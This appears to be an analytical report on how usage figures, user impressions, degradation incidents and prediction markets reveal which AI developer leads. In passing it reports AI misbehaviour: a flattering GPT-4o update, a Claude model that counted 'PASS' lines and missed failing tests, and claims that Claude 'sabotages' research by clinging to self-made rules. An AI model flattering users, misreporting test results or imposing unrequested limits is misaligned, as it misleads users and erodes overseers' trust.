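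Contracts and security rules limit a company's choice before anyone compares models. Until late 2025, Microsoft's Azure cloud offered OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's, so a company that bought all its AI through Azure could not have chosen Claude, even if its programmers preferred it. Amplifying lists the business features of 15 coding agents, and only five of them can run on a customer's own servers or private cloud. A bank that requires this has to pick one of those five, even if another tool has the best model.

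Habit favors the company whose product people tried first. For most people that was OpenAI, through ChatGPT, and Ramp credits this head start for much of OpenAI's early success with businesses. The effect of brand is harder to isolate. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost nearly 90% less than closed ones with the same Intelligence Index score, yet handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's text in December 2025. Buyers may distrust less familiar brands, but they may also have noticed weaknesses that the index doesn't measure.

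The same doubt applies to a case in which the most used model was not the best on a benchmark. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on a coding test, compared with 60.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched off. Claude also cost more than twice as much, at $3 per million input tokens against $1.25. Yet Fradkin (2025) reported in *Demand for LLMs* that Claude remained well ahead in use on OpenRouter. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the test didn't measure, or that brand and better integration with coding tools kept people loyal. The comparison was also unfair to Google at first, because OpenRouter had only a free version of Gemini with a cap on use.

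### How soon customers move

Looking at new releases avoids some of these confounders. If a developer replaces a model with a better one at the same price, q changes while p and h stay about the same, so a sudden shift in use is likely to reflect quality. Demirer and colleagues found that developers of closed models often price a new version like the old one. On OpenRouter, programming work moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, and then to Claude 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. Use of a new model typically jumped and then settled within a few weeks. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 existed in February of that year.

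This is good evidence that app makers notice improvements, but mostly within one developer's range of models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of rival models did not visibly change. Other launches added users without taking them from other models. According to the University of Maryland, a study of app-store data from 2023 to 2025 found the same for consumers, as big launches tended to coincide with growth for AI assistants as a whole. A rival's launch can therefore lower a developer's market share even if nobody leaves. For example, a developer that handles 50 of 100 units of text will fall to a 33% share if a newcomer brings in 50 more.

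Users are slower to move simple tasks to newer models. By late 2025, they had switched to newer ones for programming and legal work but were still sending trivia and marketing questions to an older version of Gemini. This makes sense if the older model already handled those questions well. Use in demanding fields will therefore reflect an advance in capability sooner than total use does.

Paying consumers now seem more willing to switch developers than those earlier findings suggest. Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major releases and that consumers increasingly treat the services as substitutes. Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, reports that Anthropic's share of buyers tripled between January and April 2026, after it released Claude 4.6. OpenAI still had almost five times as many paying consumers in April. The change in Anthropic's share is better evidence about its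 new model than the size of that share, which mainly reflects ChatGPT's head start.

Anthropic took months to overtake OpenAI in business adoption. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* puts adoption in October 2025 at 14.3% of businesses for Anthropic and 35.8% for OpenAI. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* puts Anthropic at 19.5% in January and 30.6% in March, after a gain of about six points in one month. Anthropic passed OpenAI in April, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

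Over those six months Anthropic gained 20 percentage points, while OpenAI lost only three or four. The share of businesses paying for any AI rose by about six points, so most of Anthropic's new customers must already have been paying another developer. Ramp says that 43% of Anthropic's customers "switched" from another company, but OpenAI's small loss suggests that many added Claude without giving up ChatGPT, unless OpenAI won enough new customers to replace nearly all who left.

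Ramp first reported 32.3% for OpenAI in April, but Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) gives 39% for May. OpenAI had barely grown in the previous year, so Ramp probably changed its method or sample. In the newer figures, OpenAI's share rose from 39.8% in August to about 40.6% in September, when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and stayed there in October. OpenAI gained fewer than one in a hundred businesses despite Astra's strength in mathematics. Few businesses need research-level mathematics, and a business that already paid OpenAI couldn't raise the index by using Astra.

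Customer counts lag behind current opinion because most customers stay from month to month. According to Ramp, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing about 4% of their business customers a month in early 2026. At that rate, 61% of customers remain after a year, so a developer with many customers could fall behind in capability and still have the most customers a year later. First-time buyers have no existing provider to stay with. Ramp found that Anthropic was already winning about 70% of the first-time buyers who chose between the two while OpenAI still had more business customers. Anyone following that figure would have expected Anthropic to overtake OpenAI before it did.

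Consumers leave faster. Depending on the developer, only 20% to 45% are still paying after a year. A bank's data look less dramatic, with an average subscription of seven months, according to CBS News.

A study of more than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter found that some models' first users stayed much longer than those who arrived later. a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* attributes this to people who have a job that no existing model can do. When a new model can do it, they build their software around that model and have little reason to leave. Later arrivals are more often just trying it out. If this explanation is right, an unusually loyal first group is a sign that a model did something its rivals couldn't.

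The theory is plausible, but a16z, a venture capital firm, invests in AI companies that would be worth more if users stayed loyal. Early users may also stay because rebuilding their software would be expensive. And loyalty to a model isn't the same as loyalty to its developer. When a customer moves from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7, the older model loses a user but Anthropic doesn't, so developers' shares could be much steadier even though models on OpenRouter turn over quickly.

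### Which usage figures reflect capability

Spending and usage figures are most informative when they cover people who are free to choose and can tell whether the work succeeded. Shifts in programming traffic just after a release come closest to this, if prices haven't changed. First-time buyers' choices are also useful, although fashion and advertising influence them. Continued spending on expensive models when cheaper ones are available is another good sign, because a business that can check the results has little reason to pay more for no benefit. In October, the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of the token spending Kharazian tracked, slightly more than in September, even as average prices fell.

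The number of consumer subscribers and the share of businesses that pay a developer any amount mainly reflect distribution. Total revenue is a somewhat better measure of capability because heavy users count for more, but it also depends on price, sales effort and the supply of computing power. Public GitHub totals for AI coding tools largely reflect which tools label their contributions.

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the business spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, so even the better figures mostly reflect programming. Anthropic's rise among businesses in 2026 is fairly strong evidence that its models were worth their price for that work, and it is consistent with Fable 5.2's later lead on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects. It is not evidence that Anthropic was ahead in mathematics or science, where few of these customers spend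 money. OpenAI's much larger consumer base and Google's few separate sales to businesses also don't show whose models are more capable.

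## When have impressions beaten measurement, and when have they misled?

Users have sometimes noticed a fault weeks before any test revealed it. They have also approved a worse model and dismissed a better one. To judge such a case fairly, we need to know what users said, what measurements showed at the time, and what later evidence settled the matter. We also need to know when users said it, because otherwise a vague feeling can look like foresight.

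Even well-dated cases can't show how often user impressions are right, because people pick out the famous ones after the fact. Suppose forums produce 100 waves of complaints in a year, ten of which reflect a real fault. If AI developers publish reports on eight of those ten but on only two of the 90 false alarms, someone who reads all the reports will conclude that users are right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. Individual cases are more useful for finding out why an impression was right or wrong.

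### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude had got worse. One user's blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), described "dumber edits, lost context" and contradictions in Claude Code. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and did not open an investigation until late August. It acknowledged two faults on September 8, and its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the case as closed on September 17.

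Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the trouble to the systems that run the models. From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. From August 25, a wrong setting put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. A change at about the same time exposed a compiler bug that could exclude the most probable next word.

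The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one person could get bad responses for a whole session while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

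Anthropic's tests did not show what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault this rare is also hard to detect with a test of ordinary size. If a model normally solves 70% of 500 tasks, random error alone can move its score by four points either way. A fault that ruins 0.8% of the tasks lowers the score by about half a point, and one that affects 16% lowers it by less than three points if the model recovers three times in four. Users send millions of requests, so they will encounter a rare fault thousands of times.

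The early complaints were still weak evidence. Under 1% of one model's requests were affected in early August, so many of the complaints then probably had another cause. The spike in complaints on August 29 was much better evidence because it came on the day of the traffic change. Anthropic saw the spike but did not connect it to the change.

Users were therefore right that something had broken. Some suspected that Anthropic was weakening its models to save computing power, which the company denies and outsiders can't check. Fixing the servers restored Claude, so the faults had no bearing on whether it was more capable than its rivals.

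### Later complaints about Claude Code and Codex

A similar episode began in March 2026, this time in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes.

| Change to Claude Code | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Less intelligent answers |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition |
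| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

Anthropic's tests again failed to reproduce the problem at first. Many of its staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated experiment hid the deletion bug from them. The company had tested the word limit for weeks without seeing any harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially implied that users were largely to blame.

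Anthropic chose medium reasoning effort to reduce delays, even though its own tests had shown that this gave slightly less intelligent results. Users who thought the company had knowingly cut the model's reasoning were right about that change, which Anthropic had announced inside the product. Anthropic nonetheless says it never intentionally degrades its models.

They were less right to blame the model because, as Willison (2026) pointed out, the faults were all in the harness. Other companies' software, which reaches Claude through a separate interface, was unaffected. In March, a programmer using Claude Code and one using Claude through another company's tool could have honestly disagreed about whether Claude had declined.

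Several numbers that people cited at the time were no more reliable than the impressions. BridgeMind, which runs a coding benchmark, claimed to have proved that Claude Opus 4.6 was "nerfed" because its accuracy on a test of how often it makes up facts had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) reports computer scientist Paul Calcraft's objection that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one made-up fact. The timing was also wrong, because by the time Okoth's article appeared on April 13, Anthropic had reversed the effort change and fixed the deletion bug, and the word limit was still three days away. The test therefore didn't support users' complaints about March, although they had good reason to complain.

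Nolan cites findings from the security firm Veracode as evidence of the decline, but Veracode found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, almost the same as the 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. An analysis of 6,800 Claude Code sessions, which Okoth also describes, is harder to dismiss. It found that the depth of the model's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes. Either Anthropic's explanation is incomplete, or the model, which can adjust how much it reasons, was reasoning less without performing much worse.

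By contrast, Tibo (2025) concluded in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* on October 31 that no single large fault explained a lasting decline in OpenAI's Codex. Complaints had grown around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on September 15, although OpenAI saw no sign of a problem in its own use or product data. The company assigned a team to the question full-time for a week, moved all its staff to the setup customers had, and sorted through more than 100 reports a day.

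The team did find smaller problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also summarises a long conversation when it runs out of room, and its accuracy fell each time it did so. More sessions were reaching that point, and users were connecting more tools. A programmer could therefore get worse results from an unchanged model because their sessions had become longer and more complicated.

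In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch describes tracking down another fault in January 2026, one that OpenAI's inquiry had missed. It had entered the Codex command-line program on October 1 and was still there when the inquiry ended. The user submitted a cause, a way to reproduce the fault and timings, and a fix followed within a day or so. This fault can't explain complaints from September, but it is a reason not to treat a developer's failure to find a problem as proof that none exists.

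Complaints are so common that their existence means little. *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026), published by The AI Downside, a site that collects criticism of AI, quotes programmers who called Claude Fable 5.1 a step backwards within about a day of its release on September 1, 2026. Over the following weeks, the model scored at least as well as OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. One complaint in the same collection is more useful because others can check it. A Claude Opus model ran a set of tests and searched the output for the word "PASS", so it overlooked the tests that failed.

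In a dispute that is still unresolved, programmer Pietro Schirano wrote on November 24 that Claude models "sabotage" machine-learning research at every stage, and many others agreed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Claude sometimes becomes too attached to rules it makes for itself during long tasks (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). The suspicion has a precedent, because in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that quietly weakened some answers about AI development, then apologised after an outcry.

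Schirano's critics and supporters can both examine Claude's output, but neither group can tell from it why Claude went wrong. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training, leaving it about as capable as Opus 5.5 in that area. If so, users who find Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for AI research are right about the released model, but they can't infer from it how good a model Anthropic can build.

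### The flattering GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on April 28 (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

Before the release, OpenAI got conflicting impressions of the update from users and testers. Users responded well to it in A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product. Some of the company's testers felt that the model was slightly "off", although their instructions were to look at tone and style and did not mention flattery. OpenAI's formal evaluations did not reveal the problem either, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, and the company went with the A/B results. Complaints after the release showed that the few uneasy testers had been right, despite the favorable response from a much larger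 sample of users.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as a thumbs-up on a single answer, and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is plausible, but the public objected within three days, so a slightly longer test may not have been enough. How such tests add up opinions may matter more. If 60% of users mildly enjoy a warmer tone and 5% find it alarming, a count of approvals will favour the update, however serious the minority's reasons are.

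More users would not have helped, because the error was in what OpenAI asked them. The expert testers' unease was too vague to settle anything by itself, but it would have been a good reason to test for flattery. The case also concerns how a model behaves rather than how capable it is, so it could not have shown whether OpenAI was ahead of Google or Anthropic.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many users called it a disappointment. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists its assessment of GPT-5 under the same date. METR put the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at 2 hours 17 minutes. The previous record, held by xAI's Grok 4, was 1 hour 50 minutes. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which METR had assessed in April, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes.

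Whether the disappointed users were wrong depends on what they meant. If they meant that GPT-5 was weaker than o3, METR's results are evidence against them, though not overwhelming. The 95% interval for GPT-5's time horizon ran from about one hour to four and a half, which includes o3's estimate. At a stricter standard of 80% success, the horizons were close, at 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 20 for o3. But both models attempted largely the same tasks, so they share some of the uncertainty, and the comparison is firmer than the interval suggests.

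If users meant that GPT-5 was a smaller step than its name had led them to expect, METR's numbers support them. The horizon grew by 49% in 113 days, and at that rate it would double in:

113 × ln 2 / ln(137/92) ≈ 197 days

That is about six and a half months, close to the seven months METR had estimated as the long-run trend, so GPT-5 was in line with an already rapid rate of improvement.

Some people went further and concluded that progress was stalling, but they turned out to be wrong. In November METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and described it as an on-trend improvement. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched in February 2026, was about 12 hours.

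Users and METR may also have been judging different models. ChatGPT sent each question either to a version of GPT-5 that reasoned at length or to one that answered at once, and METR tested the reasoning version. Someone who asked a few casual questions might barely have used it.

A time horizon is also not the right test of every impression. METR gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a time horizon of only 39 minutes, less than half of o3's, yet Arena voters that spring and summer preferred it to every rival. METR's tasks are largely software work that an agent does alone, so the voters who preferred Gemini may have been right that it was better at conversation.

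### Coding agents in late 2025

Programmers' reports of a sudden improvement in coding agents are the best-known case of users being right. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the excitement about agents exaggerated. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* quotes Karpathy as saying in late January 2026 that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December. Karpathy wrote 80% of their code by hand in November and left 80% of it to agents in December.

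This report is more credible than an ordinary enthusiastic post because Karpathy had publicly taken the opposite view a few months earlier and described a change in working habits, not just in feelings. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also described a sudden improvement since December, but OpenAI sells one of the agents.

It is less clear that users were ahead of the measurements. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published on November 19, showed no unusual jump. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the same month. METR's first estimate of the horizon for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, nearly three times as long as for Opus 4.5, which implies about five hours for the earlier model. METR had measured Opus 4.5 by January, when Karpathy's account appeared. The programmers who changed their habits in December may have done so before seeing any such figure, but an account written afterwards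 can't establish that.

Steady progress can also feel like a threshold to the people who use it. METR's curve for the chance that a model completes a task is roughly:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's horizons at 50% and 80% success imply that b is about 0.8. If the other models had the same b, their chances of completing a one-hour task would be as follows.

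| Model | Time horizon | Chance of success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 66% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 h | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 88% |

A programmer who delegates one-hour jobs only when the agent is at least 75% likely to succeed would have delegated none of them in early November and all of them by December, even though each step in the table is modest. Karpathy could therefore be right that programming changed suddenly while METR was right that capability was growing fairly smoothly. But the figures are too uncertain to rule out a real jump in capability, since the interval for Codex-Max alone ran from 75 to 350 minutes.

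Later evidence supports the programmers on the practical point. Notably, refusals to work without AI spoiled METR's second productivity trial, and Claude Code use grew rapidly in JetBrains' surveys.

### OpenAI's return with GPT-5.5

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026. A day later, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) wrote in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* that the model had "arrived at the frontier" and was better than every other model at some tasks. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose engineers had coded almost exclusively with Claude, but most were now switching between Claude and OpenAI's Codex depending on the job.

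Kan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, running in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.6 to build a dashboard modelled on an existing one. Claude reproduced the homepage, which Codex left out, but it invented many numbers and put Nvidia's chips in charts of Google's. Codex's data was much more accurate. The engineers concluded that Claude was better at guessing what a user wanted and Codex better at difficult, narrowly defined problems. Some of them took to starting projects with Claude and finishing them with Codex.

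Benchmark results were mixed that week. GPT-5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI had recommended as a standard in February. OpenAI put that result at the bottom of its announcement. However, Veracode found that OpenAI's models introduced vulnerabilities in about 30% of tasks, far less often than Claude did. A time horizon was no help on release day, since METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements may come some time after a release or not at all.

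The engineers' judgment has held up reasonably well. By August, GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version for long reasoning, was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the share of programmers using Codex had grown about fivefold since January. This supports the claim that OpenAI had caught up. Kan and colleagues claimed only that, and said explicitly that they had not found GPT-5.5 decisively better at coding in general.

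Claude Code was faulty for part of the few weeks of early access that OpenAI gave them, a weakness in the comparison that they could hardly have avoided. Several of the engineers had independently noticed that Opus 4.6 was behaving strangely. Opus 4.7 had been out for only eight days, and for the first four, Claude Code included an instruction to keep its text short. Some of Codex's apparent advantage may therefore have come from temporary faults in Claude Code.

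### What separates the good calls from the bad

An impression is more informative when it comes from repeated use on real work, when someone can check the result, when the user compares the model with a known earlier one, and when the people reporting it are independent of each other. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Impression | Repeated real use | Checkable result | Known comparison | Independent observers | Outcome |
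|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude is worse, August–September 2025 | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Partly | Right about a fault |
| Claude Code is worse, March–April 2026 | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Partly | Right about a fault |
| Codex is worse, autumn 2025 | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Partly | Only small faults found |
| Users like the new GPT-4o, April 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Misleading |
| GPT-5 is a disappointment, August 2025 | Little | Rarely | Partly | Little | Wrong about capability, fair about expectations |
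| Coding agents have improved, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Right |
| OpenAI has caught up, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Right |

Repeated use seems to matter most. The two impressions that misled people about a model came from brief reactions, while the accurate ones came from people who had worked with a product for weeks. But the Codex complaints also came from regular users. Long use helps a programmer notice a change, but it also changes the programmer's projects, tools and expectations, any of which can make an unchanged model seem worse.

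Others can act on a user's report if it includes a result they can check. Otherwise it only expresses a mood. A stranger can confirm that an English answer contains Thai characters, that a homepage is missing from a dashboard, or that a set of steps reproduces a slow program. Anthropic credited users who posted specific, reproducible examples with helping it find the faults of 2026. The forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading* mixes complaints about weak answers with others about Codex hanging and about OpenAI's rules, so counting its posts would not show which of these had become more common.

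Nearly every case involved a comparison with a known earlier version, so these cases can't show how much such a comparison helps. There is still good reason to value it, because a person who gives the old and new models the same job holds the task and their own habits constant, while a person who compares GPT-5 with what they had imagined has no fixed standard. The comparison must also hold the product constant. Users who thought Opus 4.6 had declined were comparing Claude Code in April with Claude Code in February, and the harness had changed while the model had not.

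Forming impressions independently prevents people from copying one another, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. Users in OpenAI's A/B tests didn't influence one another but still approved a flattering model, because most people enjoy flattery. The SemiAnalysis engineers worked at one company and probably discussed GPT-5.5 daily, yet they were right because they could run the code and look at the charts. Independence helps most when each observer has a fair chance of being right alone, for example when several of those engineers separately noticed that Claude Code had become erratic.

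## How should forecasters use impressions?

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, offer a single probability that a company leads. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents means roughly a 40% chance. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) puts trading in Polymarket's June 2026 market at $22.3 million. Polymarket defines the "best AI model" in that market as the one that tops Arena's text ranking, so its traders are betting on user impressions.

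### The rule behind "best AI model"

Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* resolves to the company whose model ranks highest in Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern time on June 30, with style control (the correction for length and formatting) turned off. If models tie on rank, the higher Arena score wins, including decimals that the table doesn't show. If those are equal too, the company that comes first alphabetically wins. In May the market had about $5 million in volume from 7,380 traders.

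In practice, the model with the highest score wins, because score breaks ties for first place. Several models can share first place when their margins of error overlap, but the highest-scoring model is always among them, since no other model's interval can lie entirely above its own. A lead of 0.1 points therefore counts as much as a lead of 50, even if a careful reader would call the two models level.

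Polymarket had a parallel market with almost the same title, *Which company has top AI model end of June?* It used the same table, time and tiebreakers, but with style control on, and had about $1 million in volume in mid-May. A company whose models write long, heavily formatted answers could win the "best" market and lose the "top" one under their respective rules.

Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, offers contracts on named models instead. Polymarket's Anthropic contract pays if any Claude model comes first, while a Kalshi buyer has to pick the right one. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but all three of Kalshi's contracts lost because none named the winning model. Claude Opus 4.6 won on Kalshi in April, May and June, although Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 in mid-April. Traders who bet that the newer model would rank higher lost their money.

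DeFi Rate lists Polymarket's winners for 15 months. Google won from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic from February to September, and Google again in October. OpenAI won none of those months, yet during them its GPT-5 set METR's record for the length of task a model can complete, and its GPT-5.5 Pro matched Anthropic's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The list shows only who led one ranking, so it would badly mislead anyone who used it to judge which developer was most capable.

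### The GPT-5 market in August 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, its chance on Polymarket of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour, according to Marcus (2025) in *GPT-5*, a critical essay. Marcus presents the drop as a sign of how much credibility OpenAI had lost.

OpenAI's price may instead have fallen because of how the market was settled. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* records that the market paid out on the highest Arena score with style control off. GPT-5 took first place in Arena's main text ranking, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61*, and CSET's *Worth Knowing* reports that it also topped Artificial Analysis's composite of benchmarks. With style control off, however, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by 1,471 points to 1,462. If the market had used the ranking with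 style control on, OpenAI would have been in first place, and its price would more likely have risen than fallen.

The resolution rule was therefore probably the main cause of the fall in price. Disappointment may also have contributed, since the price doesn't show why people sold. Traders had expected GPT-5 to lead even without the correction, and it didn't, so the fall partly reflected real news. But that news was about voters' taste, and the benchmark results published at the time were good for OpenAI.

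The size of the fall also suggests that the rule caused it. The probability fell from 75% to 14%, so the odds fell by a factor of 18, from 3:1 to about 0.16:1. Checking the table that would decide the bet could justify such a large change, but mixed reviews from a few hours of use hardly could.

A tiny difference in quality between two models can make a nearly certain bet. PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025) quotes a Kalshi user who called the contest "a tight race on LMArena" and couldn't understand why the prices were so lopsided. A nine-point lead means that voters prefer the leading model only 51% of the time. But if new votes before the deadline are likely to move the gap by about five points in either direction (one standard deviation), the leader stays ahead 96% of the time, as long as nobody releases a better model first.

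### A market on a coding benchmark

Kalshi also runs a market that doesn't depend on votes. Under the terms in Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL*, the market pays out on the company whose model has the highest "Coding Average" on the benchmark LiveBench. If two companies tie for first, holders of each winning contract get 50 cents. Kalshi ignores any later correction to the scores.

In December 2025, a forecaster who looked only at this kind of market would have had a very different idea of Google's position from one who looked only at Polymarket's. Robinhood's *Which AI company will have the best coding model on Jan 1* priced OpenAI at 72 cents, Anthropic at 26 and Google at 6. These prices add up to 104 cents, so a forecaster should divide each by 1.04, which gives OpenAI 69%, Anthropic 25% and Google 6%. That same month, Google won Polymarket's market on Arena's text ranking, which had $36.3 million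 in volume.

A benchmark removes voters' taste from the question, but the contract terms still matter. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from late August, describes Kalshi's market for the end of 2026. Claude Fable 5 led LiveBench's coding table with 85.99, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94. A model that Abacus.AI had adapted from another company's model was fifth, but Kalshi had no contract for Abacus.AI. If an unlisted company finishes first, all nine of Kalshi's contracts pay nothing.

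Traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents. An eight-member panel gave it a median probability of 35.0%, slightly less than OpenAI's 36.7%, and put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. The panel expected new releases before the deadline to matter more than the two-point lead. That seems reasonable, because each company could release several models in the remaining four months. Only the result on December 31 can show whose forecast was closer, and it will be a single data point.

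### What a price forecasts

| Contract | What a high price predicts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, style control off | One of the company's models will have the highest uncorrected text score at noon on the chosen day | Whether it would lead after a correction for length and formatting |
| Polymarket, style control on | One of its models will have the highest corrected text score | Whether it is better at long or difficult work |
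| Kalshi, named model | That model will be first in the text ranking at 10 a.m. | Whether its developer has another model that is better |
| Kalshi, LiveBench coding | One of the company's models will have the highest coding average | Whether it does better on whole projects |

None of these prices measures the size of a lead. On November 24, 2026, Polymarket's market for the end of the month priced Google at 97.25%, but IT之家's table for the preceding week implies that voters would prefer Google's best model to the best from any other company only about 52% of the time. Google's price was also high because it had three models at the top, so if one slipped, another could still settle the market in Google's favor.

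A very low price also doesn't mean that a company has weak models. On October 13, 商傳媒 reported that Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70% chance of topping the text ranking for October and OpenAI less than 1%, and described the prices as a judgment of the companies' technical strength. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had recently saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The traders had good reason to think that OpenAI would not top the text ranking, but the contract didn't cover mathematics.

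To use a market price in a forecast about capability, a forecaster has to estimate how closely the two are linked. Suppose that a company has a 50% chance of having the best model for long practical work if it tops the text ranking, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. (These numbers are invented.) At a price of 97%, its chance of having the best model for that work is:

0.97 × 0.50 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.49

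At a market price of 60%, the forecast would be 38%. A 37-point jump in the price would therefore justify changing the forecast by only 11 points.

A price is also less reliable when little money is behind it. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* had only about $10,000 in volume from 89 traders in mid-June, so one person could have moved the price with a modest bet. A Kalshi spokesperson told PYMNTS that the company's markets were a "source of truth" about AI progress. Such markets can be a good source on the specific question traders bet on. In late August 2025, traders on Kalshi gave Google a 58% chance of finishing the year first in Arena's ranking, and those on Polymarket gave it 66%. Google did finish first.

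Prices may sometimes contain information that users can't have. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a handful of accounts that bet on OpenAI releasing a new model by December 13, 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. If insiders do trade, an unexplained price movement could be a hint about an unreleased model. But those bets were about a release date, and someone can know when a model will be released without knowing how good it is.

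### Combining signals

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a price, a ranking and a few users' reports. It is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × P(signal if the company leads) / P(signal if it doesn't)

Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 2 that a company leads, or 33%. Experienced users then report that its new model is the best they have tried. If such reports are twice as likely when the company leads as when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. A second independent signal of the same strength raises them to 2 to 1, or 67%.

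If the second signal only repeats the first, it adds nothing. Most real cases lie somewhere in between. To see how quickly the value falls, suppose that a favourable report has a 60% chance of appearing if the company leads and a 30% chance if it doesn't. A second writer copies the first with some probability and otherwise tests the model independently. After a favourable first report, a favourable second one has these effects:

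| Chance that the second writer copies | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 67% |
| 50% | 1.23 | 55% |
| 80% | 1.07 | 52% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 50% |

With an 80% chance of copying, for example, the ratio is (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 0.92 / 0.86. A forecaster who overlooks copying and counts five favourable posts as independent would raise the probability from 33% to 94%. If four of the posts repeat the first, the probability should be 50%.

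In this example, an unfavourable second report keeps its full weight however common copying is, unlike a favourable one. A writer who copies can't contradict the first report, so the unfavourable report must come from somebody who tested the model. Its likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.7, which lowers the probability from 50% to 36%. This is a reason to read the dissenting posts in a thread before the tenth post that agrees, provided that the dissenters aren't just fans of another company.

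In GPT-5's first days, *notes and updates on gpt 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described itself as a summary of opinions from X. People on X were mostly disappointed before the post's writer had access to the model, and some were already pushing back their forecasts of AI progress. A reader who counted both the posts on X and the forum post would have counted the same evidence twice.

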